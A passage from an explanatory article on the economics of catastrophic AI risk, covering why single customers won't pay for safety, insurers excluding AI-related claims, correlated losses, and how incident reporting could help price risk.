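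Preventing a catastrophe is worth little to any single customer. The fictional developer's $2 billion measure, for example, would cut the yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster by 1 in 2,000. If one bank would suffer a thousandth of the harm, the measure would save it $2.5 million a year on average. Even if such banks took all of that loss into account, 800 of them would have to share the cost, and each would rather let the others pay.

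### Why insurers are backing away

An insurer can require precautions before it sells a policy, or charge a careless company more. Armilla, a specialist firm, tests AI models before offering cover for some of their mistakes. But several large insurers want less exposure to AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard wording for many insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

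These exclusions mostly affect companies that use AI, which then have to bear the losses themselves or ask the developer to cover them. That could make these customers more demanding, but it could also change very little if they keep using the same model and hope to avoid losses.

Insurers can usually survive one large loss, but a fault in a popular model could cause thousands of losses at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company using AI, but not a developer's mistake that led to 10,000 claims. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in 2025, though one person familiar with the policy said it was much less. Even $300 million would cover only about 0.006% of a $5 trillion disaster.

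Insurers also have almost no record of AI disasters to base prices on. Suppose five developers each operate for five years. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster per year, there is about a 98% chance that none of them will have one. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100, there is still about a 78% chance that none will. The fair premium is ten times higher in the second case, but five years without a disaster would barely help an insurer tell which case it is in.

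Laws that require developers to report serious incidents, such as California's SB 53, could give insurers more information for assessing risk. Reports of near misses would be especially useful, because insurers could learn which developers' safeguards keep failing before a failure causes a disaster.
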